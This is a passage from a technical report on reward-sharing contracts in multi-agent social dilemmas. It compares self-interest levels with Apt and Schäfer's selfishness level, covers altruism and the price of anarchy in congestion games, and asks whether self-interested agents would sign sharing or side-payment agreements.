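The limit now comes from player 1's reward, which both of the others need a share of, rather than from player 1's own temptation to defect. In its hardest case, player 1 gives up 7 by cooperating and adds 4 to each of the others' rewards. To keep 0.487 of its own reward, it must receive fractions of theirs that total 0.852. The others give away 0.513 each, or 1.026 together, which is more than enough. Under equal sharing, they would give half of this to each other instead of to player 1.

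### Four patterns of interaction

Willis and colleagues also study four patterns that can involve any number of players. Connected players play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt with each other, and each player chooses one action for all its games.

- In the ring, each player's action affects one neighbour.
- In the fully mixed group, everyone plays everyone else and averages the results.
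- In the distance-weighted circle, everyone also plays everyone else, but the payoffs halve with each step around the circle. They count for 1/2 between immediate neighbours, 1/4 between players two steps apart, and so on.
- In the group with a central player, that player plays each of the others and adds up the results, while the others play only the central player.

For a given base game, s* is the same in all four patterns because each has the same ratio between what a cooperator gives up and what the others gain in total. The table shows s* and g* when a cooperator gives 3 and a defector gains 1. The formula M/(M + g) gives the values for the circle with 3, 10 and 100 players.

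| | 3 players | 10 players | 100 players | Very large group | Very large group, Chicken or Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s*, all four patterns | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| g*, ring | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| g*, distance-weighted circle | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| g*, fully mixed group | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| g*, central player | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

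In the ring, g* stays constant because adding players doesn't change the incentives of those already there. A cooperator still gives up 1 and adds 3 to one neighbour's reward, and that neighbour can still offset the cooperator's loss by sharing a quarter of its own reward.

In the circle, a defector gains a little from every game it plays, including those with distant players. The weights of these games are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and so on, and they never add up to more than 2, so a cooperator gives up at most 2 however large the group becomes. Its immediate neighbours each gain 1.5. The formula therefore gives a limit of 1.5/(1.5 + 2) = 3/7, or about 0.43, at which each player can keep 3/7 of its reward and pass 2/7 to each of its two neighbours. Distant players benefit from its cooperation without sharing their reward with it, but they also cooperate because their own neighbours share reward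 with them.

In the fully mixed group, a cooperator benefits all the others equally rather than a particular set of neighbours. Rearranging the payments therefore gains nothing, so g* equals s* and falls as s* falls.

The group with a central player behaves differently from the ring, even though each outer player's cooperation benefits only one other player, because that player is the same for all of them. Every outer player therefore needs a share of the same reward. With ten players, the central player can keep 1/4 of its reward and pass 1/12 to each of the other nine. An outer player that cooperates then receives 1/12 of 3, or 0.25, so it can keep at most 1/4 of the 1 it would gain by defecting. With a hundred players, the central player has to divide its reward among 99 others, so everyone has to keep less.

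Willis and colleagues conclude that g* stays stable as a group grows if agents mainly affect a local neighbourhood, but tends to zero if their connections increase with the group's size. They add that the most connected agent may set the limit for everyone. For example, a thousand farms around a lake could keep as much of their income as three farms could if each affected only the next one, but they would have to share almost all of it if they all polluted the lake equally.

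### Excess reward

When an agent gives away part of its reward, it weakens its own temptation to defect and gives the recipients a reason to cooperate. It may have to give away more to remove its own temptation than the recipients need as an incentive. Willis and colleagues call the difference excess reward.

A two-player example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the first player's payoffs doubled, where g* and s* are both 3/5. At that level, the second player gives up 0.6 by cooperating and adds 6 to the first player's reward, so a tenth of that reward would be enough to compensate it. But the first player has to give away 2/5 of its reward, because it would defect if it kept more than 3/5. The remaining 3/10 is excess that the second player doesn't need as an incentive but receives anyway, because there are no other players.

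The excess can be much larger when one player is central. In the group of ten, each outer player must give away 3/4 of its reward. The central player keeps 1/4 of its own, so defecting against all nine would be worth 9/4, or 2.25, to it. If each outer player gives the central player 1/12 of its reward, the central player receives 9 × 3/12, also 2.25, by cooperating. The other 2/3 that each outer player gives away serves only to stop that outer player from defecting.

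This excess reward must go to other players, because the agreement may not destroy rewards. If the outer players pass all of it to the central player, then when everyone cooperates the central player ends up with 27 and the others with 3 each, the same as without transfers. If each outer player instead divides its excess equally among the other outer players, which is reward exchange, the central player ends up with 9 and the others with 5 each. Cooperation is equally secure in both cases, so g* does not determine which division is fair.

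Willis and colleagues detect excess reward in an irregular game by letting the rows of the matrix add up to less than one. If cooperation remains dominant with part of an agent's reward unassigned, that part is excess. In the irregular three-player game, players 2 and 3 have about 0.17 of excess reward between them, because they give away 1.026 and player 1 needs only 0.852.

### How many payments are needed

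Reward exchange among ten agents involves 90 transfers, since every agent shares with every other. The best matrix for the ring has only 10. In the distance-weighted circle, sharing with both immediate neighbours takes 20 transfers, but 10 are enough if each agent shares with only one of them. From such examples, Willis and colleagues suggest, without settling the question, that the best transfer matrices may tend to be sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero.

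Other games from Willis and colleagues give this idea mixed support. In the fully mixed group of ten, each player can keep 1/4 of its reward and pass the other 3/4 to a single player. This takes only 10 transfers, but spreading the transfers over everyone works equally well. With a central player, 18 transfers are enough. In a game with five unequal players, where everyone's reward depends on everyone else's, the program found only one best matrix, which uses 14 of the 20 possible transfers.

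A property of linear programs helps explain the difference. If a program like this one has a solution, it has one at a corner of the set of permitted values, where at least as many constraints hold exactly as there are unknowns. There are n² + 1 unknowns. The rows account for n of the exact constraints and the diagonal for at most n more. If k incentive constraints also hold exactly, the remaining exact constraints must be entries equal to zero, which leaves at most n + k − 1 payments between agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma versions of the four patterns, each player effectively has one incentive constraint, so k is at most n. Some best matrix therefore has fewer than two payments per player on average, however large the group. In an irregular game, an agent may be close to defecting in several situations, so more payments may be necessary. The suggestion looks sound for games with regular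 payoffs but much less certain for others.

In their later summary, Willis and colleagues add that games with a sparse best matrix tend to let agents keep more as the group grows. The fully mixed group is an exception, since 10 transfers are enough for ten players and 100 for a hundred, yet g* still falls towards zero. Agents can keep more when they have a large effect on someone whose reward isn't already claimed by many others, and sparse transfers are often a result of this.

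Research on learning agents offers a separate reason to limit the number of payments. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, study teams of agents that learn by trial and error, and ask whose rewards each agent should count when it works out how to improve. In a test with 20 agents in a ring, each agent affected the rewards of those up to four places away. The agents' estimates were most accurate when they counted the rewards of roughly this neighbourhood. Counting fewer left out some effects of an agent's own actions, and counting more added random variation that the agent couldn't influence. These agents shared a goal and paid each other nothing, so the result doesn't directly concern contracts. But an agent that receives a share of a distant agent's reward has a similar problem, because its income varies for reasons unrelated to its own choices.

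Targeted payments also require the agents to know who affects whom. Suppose the three players in the ring are wrong about this, and player 1's cooperation benefits player 3 instead of player 2. Under the matrix designed for the ring, player 1 receives nothing from player 3 and will defect. If all three had agreed to equal sharing and kept slightly less than 3/5, player 1 would still cooperate, because its incentive would depend only on the total benefit to the others.

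## Other measures of selfishness, and what counts as solving a dilemma

In Stag Hunt, agents must give away at least a third of their rewards before cooperation becomes dominant. By Apt and Schäfer's measure, the selfishness level, the game needs no correction. The two measures are calculated in almost the same way and differ mainly in what counts as solving a dilemma.

### The selfishness level

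Apt and Schäfer add α times social welfare to every player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some social optimum, an outcome with the highest possible welfare, is also a Nash equilibrium.

The calculation starts from an optimum and considers every way one player could gain by deviating alone. The appeal factor of a deviation is the deviator's gain divided by the welfare lost. A player resists the deviation if α times the lost welfare is at least as large as the gain, so α must be at least the largest appeal factor. If a game has several optima, the level is the smallest α that any of them needs.

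In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the level is 1/2. In Chicken, the gain is again 1 but the total falls only from 6 to 5, so the level is 1. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the level is 0.

The level measures how hard a conflict is to correct, not how much the players lose from it. If mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma paid 1.5 each instead of 1, the players would lose less when both defect, but the level would still be 1/2. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can have any positive level together with any ratio above 1 between the best possible welfare and the welfare of its best equilibrium.

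The level also responds to group size differently from s*. In Apt and Schäfer's Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, a cooperator gives up c and gives b to each of the others, and the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the level falls from 1/2 for two players to 1/26 for ten. But s* is 3/4 in both cases, because each agent's share in any one neighbour's reward shrinks in proportion as the number of neighbours grows. In the public goods game, which multiplies contributions by k, the level is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1). With k = 2, the level rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.95 for forty, while s* falls from 0.5 to 0.05. As the group grows further, the level never exceeds 1, but s* keeps falling.

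If a cooperator gives up reward g and the others gain L, the appeal factor is g/(L − g). The level therefore contains the same information as the ratio L/g and is no better at predicting how readily people cooperate.

### Games with an infinite level

In some games no finite α is enough. In Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction x of a shared resource and receives x × (1 − T), where T is the total everyone takes. If T exceeds 1, nobody receives anything. Social welfare is T × (1 − T), which is highest when T is 1/2. Suppose two players take 1/4 each, and one considers taking slightly more.

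| Extra amount taken | Player's gain | Welfare lost | Appeal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 0.000249 | 0.000001 | 249 |

Welfare barely changes near its maximum, so as the excess shrinks, the group's loss shrinks much faster than the player's gain. However large α is, a small enough excess is therefore still worth taking. Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, has an infinite level for the same reason.

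Apt and Schäfer conclude that no amount of involvement in the group's welfare will lead these players to a social optimum. That is true of the exact optimum, but the players can get close to it. Two selfish players take 2/3 of the resource between them and reach 89 percent of the maximum welfare. With α = 1, they take 4/7 and reach 98 percent. For ten players, the same α raises welfare from 33 to 92 percent of the maximum. (These figures are for the equilibrium in which the players don't exhaust the resource.) Nobody expects to reach the exact optimum in a fishery or a forest, so an infinite selfishness level is a poor reason to give up on sharing there.

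### Models of altruism and their link to reward exchange

Researchers have modelled altruism in games in several ways. Elias and colleagues (2010) used the same formula as Apt and Schäfer. Chen and Kempe (2008), Caragiannis and colleagues (2010), and Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*) each used a different one. Apt and Schäfer show that all four are equivalent and give the conversions below. The last column shows the selfishness level of the Prisoner's Dilemma on each scale.

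| Model | What a player tries to maximise | Conversion | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias and colleagues | own payoff + α × welfare | α | 1/2 |
| Chen and Kempe | (1 − β) × own payoff + (β/n) × welfare | β = nα/(1 + nα) | 1/2 |
| Chen and colleagues | (1 − γ) × own payoff + γ × welfare | γ = α/(1 + α) | 1/3 |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × the others' payoffs | δ = α/(1 + 2α) | 1/4 |

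The numbers differ, but in every row the player cares three times as much about its own payoff as about the other player's, and only that ratio affects its choices. The conversion for δ stops at 1/2, beyond which a player would care more about each of the others than about itself.

Reward exchange belongs to the same family. The conversion that follows is an original calculation from the definitions, not a result taken from either paper. A player with parameter α puts a weight of 1 + α on its own payoff and α on each of the others', and these weights add up to 1 + nα. Dividing by that sum makes them add up to one, so the player in effect keeps a fraction

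s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα)

of its own reward and receives α/(1 + nα) of everyone else's. Solving for α gives

α = (1 − s)/(ns − 1).

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, α = 1/2 and n = 2 give s = 1.5/2 = 3/4, which is s*. As α rises from zero towards infinity, s falls from 1 towards 1/n, so an infinite level corresponds to an exactly equal split. In the tragedy of the commons, players have no reason to leave the optimum if they all receive the average reward, but they do have a reason if each keeps even slightly more than 1/n of its own reward.

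Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level doesn't explain where the additional reward comes from. Apt and Schäfer's rescaling largely answers this, since it divides the payoffs by 1 + nα to model a designer who can only redistribute what the players earn. Willis and colleagues also object that a single α gives every player the same stake in all the others, which is harder to answer. In the three-player ring, α = 1/2 corresponds to players keeping 3/5 of their reward, whereas players who share only with the right neighbour can keep 3/4.

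### Equilibrium or dominance

Setting α to the appeal factor g/(L − g) in the conversion gives s = L/(L + (n − 1)g), the formula for the limit on s. The selfishness level uses this formula only for deviations from the optimum, where everyone else cooperates in a social dilemma, whereas s* is the lowest limit across everything the others might do.

| Game | Selfishness level | Equivalent s | s* |
|---|---|---|---|
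| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chicken | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Irregular three-agent game | 5/3 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The measures agree when the temptation to exploit cooperators is the hardest problem. They disagree in Stag Hunt, where the problem is fear that the partner will leave, and in the irregular game, where the hardest case is when one agent has already defected.

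Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, work out when correcting for greed also removes fear. They study symmetric two-player dilemmas with payoffs R for mutual cooperation, T for a lone defector and P for mutual defection. If a lone cooperator gets 0, the selfishness level is (T − R)/(2R − T). Setting α to this level always resolves Chicken, but it resolves a Prisoner's Dilemma only if P is no larger than T − R, and otherwise turns it into a Stag Hunt.

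The usual Prisoner's Dilemma just passes this test, with P = 1 and T − R = 1. If mutual defection pays 1.5 instead, the selfishness level is still 1/2, which is equivalent to each agent keeping 3/4 of its own reward. But at that share, an agent facing a defector gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so two agents who expect each other to defect can keep defecting. Cooperation becomes dominant only when each keeps less than 5/8.

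An intermediate standard would require every equilibrium to be optimal, without requiring dominance. Apt and Schäfer found that this often gives an infinite level. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for every value of α, because neither player can improve anything by switching alone. Dominance is stricter still, and social dilemmas can meet it only because Willis and colleagues define them in a way that excludes games like this one. Their definition requires every switch to cooperation to raise the total, but here the first switch from B to A leaves the total at zero.

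The appropriate standard depends on what the agents know about each other. Partners who can talk beforehand, or who have cooperated for years, may need only an equilibrium, which lets them keep more of their rewards. Strangers who must choose without contact have better reason to share the extra reward that dominance requires.

### Too Many Cooks in Prison

Willis and colleagues constructed a game to show how players can have an optimal equilibrium and still not know which action to choose. Three players play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the others and a defector takes 1, but everyone loses 1 if all three choose the same action.

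| Number of defectors | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

Willis and colleagues suggest interpreting the game as taxation. Public projects are worth more than private spending at first, but a government with too much revenue wastes some of it. The group does best when exactly one player defects, and a third cooperator lowers the total from 7 to 6. The game is therefore not a social dilemma by their definition.

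If the players each keep 3/5 of their own rewards and share the rest equally, each outcome with one defector becomes an equilibrium. The defector gets 3 and would get 2 by cooperating, while each cooperator gets 2 and would still get 2 by defecting. This is a success by Apt and Schäfer's standard, but there are three such equilibria, one for each possible defector, and every player would rather be the defector.

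Sharing still more removes the rivalry, since with an equal split all three players receive 7/3 in any of the optimal outcomes, but they still don't know who should defect. If they all follow the same rule and can't communicate, the only equilibrium is for each to cooperate with probability 5/6. Exactly one player then defects about 35 percent of the time, and the average total reward is 6.25 instead of the optimal 7.

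Equal sharing can't do better without some way to coordinate. The players are in identical positions before the exchange and remain so afterwards, so no single action can be dominant for one of them and not for the others. Unequal transfers can break the tie if the players decide in advance who will defect. With player 1 in that role, Willis and colleagues find this matrix:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
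|---|---|---|---|
| From player 1 | 3/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 |
| From player 2 | 0 | 3/11 | 8/11 |
| From player 3 | 0 | 8/11 | 3/11 |

Player 1 has no stake in the others, so it never does worse by defecting. Players 2 and 3 have large stakes in everyone else and never do worse by cooperating. The general self-interest level, g*, is 3/11, or about 0.27. This is less than the 1/3 that each would keep under an equal split. In a social dilemma, g* could not be below 1/3.

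The arrangement also leaves player 1 with only 12/11, or about 1.09, while each of the others gets about 2.95, so anyone is unlikely to volunteer for player 1's role. A public lottery to choose the defector would be simpler. Willis and colleagues agree that equal sharing at 3/5 is an appropriate solution if the players can coordinate on such a signal.

### When more altruism makes the worst outcome worse

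Coordination can fail even when everybody cares only about the group. Computer scientists measure the resulting loss with the price of anarchy, which in games about costs is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. They have studied it most closely in congestion games, where players choose among roads or other facilities that slow down as more people use them.

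When delays grow linearly with the number of users, the price of anarchy among selfish players is 5/2. Caragiannis and colleagues found that it rises as players become more altruistic. On Chen and colleagues' scale, where γ = 0 is complete selfishness and γ = 1 is complete altruism, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4γ)/(2 + γ), which reaches 3 at γ = 1.

Chen and colleagues give an example with three players that meets this bound exactly. At γ = 1, it amounts to three drivers and six roads. Each of the three main roads has a delay of 2 per car on it, and each of the three side roads has a delay of 1 per car. Each driver has a short route, with one main road and one side road, and a long route, with two main roads and one side road. If all three take their short routes, they share no roads and each has a delay of 3, for a total of 9. If all three take their long routes, every main road carries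 two cars and each driver has a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27.

Suppose everyone is on a long route and one driver considers switching to the short one. The main road on the short route already carries two cars and the side road one, so this driver's delay would be 6 + 2 = 8. A selfish driver would switch to save 1. The other two would then gain by switching too, and all three would end up on their short routes. But the first switch adds 1 to the others' combined delay, so the total stays at 27. A driver who cares only about the total therefore has no reason to switch, and the group can remain at three times the necessary delay.

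Chen and colleagues explain that altruists consider the harm a change would do to others, so they accept more outcomes as stable. Some of these additional outcomes are good, which improves the best case. The cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + γ) times the minimum cost, and this factor falls to 1 under complete altruism.

Other games follow different patterns. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) extends the analysis to traffic with so many drivers that no single one has a noticeable effect. The table applies when all players are equally altruistic and delays are linear.

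| Game | Price of anarchy | Selfish players | Complete altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, a few large players | (5 + 4γ)/(2 + γ) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Congestion, each player picks one facility from the same list | 4/(3 + γ) | 1.33 | 1 |
| Congestion, very many tiny players | 4/(3 + 2γ − γ²) | 1.33 | 1 |
| Splitting the cost of shared facilities | n/(1 − γ) | n | unlimited |

In the last row, ten players share a facility that costs 20, although one costing 1 would serve them all. A selfish player would leave, paying 1 instead of 2. An altruist would stay, because the old facility still has to be paid for and leaving alone would raise the group's bill from 20 to 21. At γ = 1/2, the player's saving and the group's extra cost balance exactly, so everyone can stay.

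These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, so they don't predict what typically happens. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic study of the effect in the real world.

### Why an equal split still resolves social dilemmas

Reward exchange at s = 1/n gives agents the same incentives as complete altruism, γ = 1. It resolves every social dilemma, yet it can leave the three drivers with three times the minimum delay. Both results hold because the road game isn't a social dilemma, as the first driver to take the short route doesn't reduce the total delay.

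In a social dilemma, agents who change their actions one at a time to raise the total reward can stop only when everyone cooperates. On the roads, they can get stuck at an outcome that they could improve only by changing their actions together. So before a group signs a contract to share more, it should check that one member's cooperation raises the total even when the others don't cooperate.

Information can sometimes replace that condition. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci let a public signal assign each player a route. Players then weigh their own delay against the delay they would cause if everyone else followed the signal. When the signal assigns the optimal routes and players give the two delays equal weight, every equilibrium is optimal. In the road example, a driver on a long route would see that this route blocks the ones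 assigned to both other drivers, and would switch.

Altruism can also make outcomes worse when only some of the players are altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied road networks in which some of the traffic is completely altruistic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest is completely selfish. In the worst case, the altruists make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. The potential harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as the altruistic fraction approaches zero or one.

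*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) identifies networks where even a few altruists are sure to help. All drivers must have access to all routes, and no part of the network may exhibit Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down. These results concern preferences, not contracts, but they suggest caution about sharing agreements that only half of a group joins. The guarantee at s = 1/n assumes that everyone has signed.

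### Games played over many steps

Roesch and colleagues take a first step towards defining the selfishness level for two-player Markov games. They look for critical states, where the players' expected future rewards from cooperative and uncooperative strategies form a social dilemma. Each critical state has its own selfishness level, and the game's level is the highest of these. A single state that offers a large gain from exploitation can therefore determine the level of an otherwise easy game, much as one hard case determined s* in the irregular three-agent game.

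Their experiments don't test this definition directly. They trained agents in two simulated dilemmas about collecting apples, Cleanup and Harvest, and set α by hand because the level was too complex to calculate. Social welfare improved noticeably in both games at α = 100. With five agents, that is equivalent to each agent keeping 20.2 percent of its own reward, compared with 20 percent in an equal split. The result supports sharing almost everything in these games, but it doesn't show how much less sharing would have been enough.

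## Whether self-interested agents would agree to share

Once agents have signed a contract that sets s below s*, each does best by cooperating. But a self-interested agent has reason to sign only if it expects to earn more with the contract than without one. It may want all the others to sign and still prefer not to sign itself.

### Contracts that need every signature

Suppose the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sign a contract under which each keeps 74 percent of its own reward, and the contract takes effect only if both sign. If both sign, both cooperate and earn 3. If either refuses, both defect and earn 1. Refusing therefore leaves an agent 2 worse off if the other signs and makes no difference if the other refuses, so each agent should sign regardless of what it expects the other to do.

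In Chicken, an agent that is sure the other driver will swerve can drive straight and earn 4, whereas the contract would give it 3. Willis and colleagues conclude from this example that, in a partial social dilemma, signing cannot be rational for every possible belief. An agent that thinks the other will swerve with probability p expects to earn 4p by driving straight, which is more than 3 only when p is above 3/4. If both agents are that confident, they will refuse to sign, drive straight and earn 0.

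The conclusion seems too broad for Stag Hunt, which is also a partial dilemma. No hunter can earn more than 4, and the contract gives both hunters 4. A hunter who already trusts the other neither gains nor loses by signing. An agent's beliefs give it a reason to refuse the contract only when it hopes to exploit a cooperator.

Even the confident driver might sign a contract that gives it a larger share. Without a contract, it expects 4 and the other driver gets 1, for a total of 5, while mutual cooperation yields 6. If a contract gives the confident driver three quarters of their combined reward and the other driver one quarter, both want the total to be as large as possible, so both swerve and receive 4.5 and 1.5. In a social dilemma, any fixed division that gives every agent a share of the total makes them all want to cooperate, because cooperation always raises the total. But an agent can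 profit by seeming more stubborn than it is.

### Choosing a share alone

Each agent might also commit separately by announcing what fraction of its reward it will give away. The following calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma is original to this report. If the first agent gives away a fraction a and the second a fraction b, the first loses 1 − a by cooperating and gets back 3b. It therefore cooperates if 3b is larger than 1 − a, and the second cooperates if 3a is larger than 1 − b.

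| First gives | Second gives | What they do | First receives | Second receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | both defect | 1 | 1 |
| just over 1/3 | 0 | only the second cooperates | about 8/3 | about 4/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | both cooperate, if they do so when indifferent | 3 | 3 |
| 0.24 | 1/4 | both defect | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.26 | 0.247 | both cooperate | 2.96 | 3.04 |

One agent can gain by sharing even if the other shares nothing. If the first agent gives away just over 1/3 of its reward, the second cooperates, because it gets back slightly more than the 1 it loses by doing so. The first gets none of the second's reward, so it defects, earns 4 and gives just over a third of that to the second. Both agents do better than under mutual defection, but their total is 4 instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated.

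If each agent gives the other exactly 1/4 of its reward, both are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Provided they cooperate when indifferent, neither gains by changing how much it gives. Giving more would only reduce the giver's own reward. Giving slightly less would make the giver more tempted to defect and leave the other agent with too small a stake in the giver's reward, so both would defect.

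This equilibrium depends entirely on what agents do when indifferent. If both gave 0.26 to be safe, each could gain by cutting its share to 0.247 while the other still gave 0.26. If both made that cut, cooperation would collapse. Committing in turn avoids this problem. If the first agent commits to 0.26, the second's best reply is just under 0.247, which is enough for both to strictly prefer cooperating. If the first offered less than 1/4, the second would reply with a share that made the first cooperate while the second defected, leaving the first with at most 4/3.

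### Staying out of an agreement

With more than two agents, some can benefit from an agreement they haven't signed. In a public goods game, suppose five players have $1 each and a fund doubles contributions and splits the total equally, so every dollar contributed returns 40 cents to each player. Players who sign a contract split their combined rewards equally. A dollar from a signatory returns a total of $1.20 to a group of three signatories but only 80 cents to a group of two, so signatories contribute only if there are at least three of them.

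| Number of signatories | Each signatory receives | Each outsider receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| 4 | $1.60 | $2.60 |
| 5 | $2.00 | – |

Once three of the five agents have signed, neither of the other two wants to join, because joining would reduce its income from $2.20 to $1.60. None of the three wants to leave, because the agreement would collapse and the leaver's income would fall from $1.20 to $1.00. The group earns $8 in total, compared with $5 if nobody signs and $10 if everybody does.

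Each agent would rather be one of the two outsiders, so even this partial agreement may not form. If all five decide independently and sign with the same probability, there are two equilibria. In one, each signs with a probability of about 31 percent, so three or more sign only about 18 percent of the time. In the other, nobody signs, because a single signature achieves nothing.

Okada (1993), in *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements*, modelled self-interested individuals who, before they act, negotiate over creating an agency to enforce cooperation. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, developed the idea into a game with three stages. Players say whether they are willing to join an organisation, the willing ones decide unanimously whether to set it up, and then everyone chooses how much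 to contribute. The organisation punishes members who don't contribute in full but has no power over outsiders. Kosfeld and colleagues prove that if every player must strictly prefer its choice at every stage, the only size of organisation that can form is the smallest that benefits its members. When each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, that organisation has three members, as in the example above. Agents have the same temptation to stay outside a sharing contract, although it motivates its members differently.

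The number of players also matters in more general negotiations. An idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase is that people with clear rights who can bargain freely will agree on an efficient outcome. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) found in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that two players reach an efficient outcome in every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency requirement. When there are more than two players and they can stay away from the negotiations, all such equilibria are inefficient in some situations.

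One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if all five sign, so that a player who refuses gets $1 instead of $2. But this works only if the others would abandon the agreement after a refusal. Four willing players would still get $1.60 each by signing a new contract among themselves, and a player who foresaw this would refuse in the hope of getting $2.60. Kosfeld and colleagues found that people in experiments often do reject partial agreements, but Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, found that groups of eight or twelve seldom reached any agreement.

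Free-riding is much less of a problem when each agent's cooperation benefits one particular neighbour. In the three-player ring, player 1's cooperation increases player 2's reward, and player 1 cooperates only because player 2 gives it a share of that reward. If player 2 refuses to sign, player 1 defects and player 2 earns 1 instead of 3, a loss that nobody else's contract can make up. All three therefore have a reason to sign if they expect the others to, even without a clause that cancels the agreement when one refuses. The free-rider problem is worst where cooperation benefits everyone equally, which is also where agents have to share most.

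### Side payments that backfire

Economists have mostly studied a more flexible promise, in which a player offers to pay a set amount if the players take certain actions. Jackson and Wilkie showed in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005) that such promises can lead to inefficient outcomes even when making them costs nothing, everyone knows all the payoffs and every promise is binding.

In their main example, two people can each pay 5 to provide one unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0.

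Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then never worse than not contributing, and both can get 2. But the first person can do better with a different promise. While the second person's promise stands, the first offers 1.1 for every contribution, including its own. The payoffs become:

| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
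| First does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first person has in effect taxed its own contribution, so it will not contribute. The second person knows this and contributes anyway, since 0.1 is better than 0. The first gets 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. The second person could have used the same trick, so the efficient pair of promises is not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie find that every equilibrium in this example is inefficient once the players can make such promises.

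They also give a simple test for two-player games. An outcome can't be the settled result of both players' promises if it gives either player less than that player could secure if it alone could make promises. In this example each could secure almost 3 that way, but their total is at most 4, so no outcome gives both players that much. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, each could also secure almost 3, by defecting and paying the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so the test doesn't rule it out.

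These promises depend on outcomes, whereas reward transfer fixes proportions that apply whatever the outcome. In the public goods example, an equal exchange with s below 3/5 makes contributing dominant for both people, and neither can attach a payment to one combination of actions. The agent that gave away a third of its reward and then defected shows that fixed proportions don't remove the problem entirely. Agents also need to choose the proportions together.

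### Small commitments in rounds

A player can also promise a payment to deter itself from an action. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken. In the best outcome, the first driver swerves and gets 1, while the second goes straight and gets 2. The first driver promises to pay 20 if that happens. This makes swerving so expensive that the first driver is certain to go straight, so the second driver's best response is to swerve. The first driver gets 2 without having to pay the 20, and the second gets 0.

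Geffner and colleagues propose limiting how much players can promise at once. In each round, players add binding promises up to a small cap, and everyone sees them. The players go on to another round only if all agree. Otherwise they stop and play the game with the promises made so far.

They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, both get 0. If they choose differently, both get −2. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. Both choosing B gives the largest total, but the second player would need compensation. With a single round of promises, the first player might offer only 1, which is just enough to stop the second from switching to A once both are expected to choose B. That leaves the second player with −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets without a deal.

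With a cap of 1 per round, the first player can instead add 1 to its promised payment for the outcome where both choose B, six times in a row:

| Round | First player's payoff if both choose B | Second player's payoff if both choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

The players then stop and choose B. If the first player skips a payment, the second ends the process and both choose A, which leaves the first with 0 instead of 4. This threat is credible because both choosing A remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who deviates from it alone loses 2, and no one can promise enough in a single round to offset that loss.

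Geffner and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind can work in almost any finite game. If the cap is small enough, players who start from an ordinary equilibrium, with some technical exceptions, can reach any division of the highest possible total that gives each of them more than that equilibrium does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the highest total is 6, they could, for example, get 3 each, or 4.5 and 1.5.

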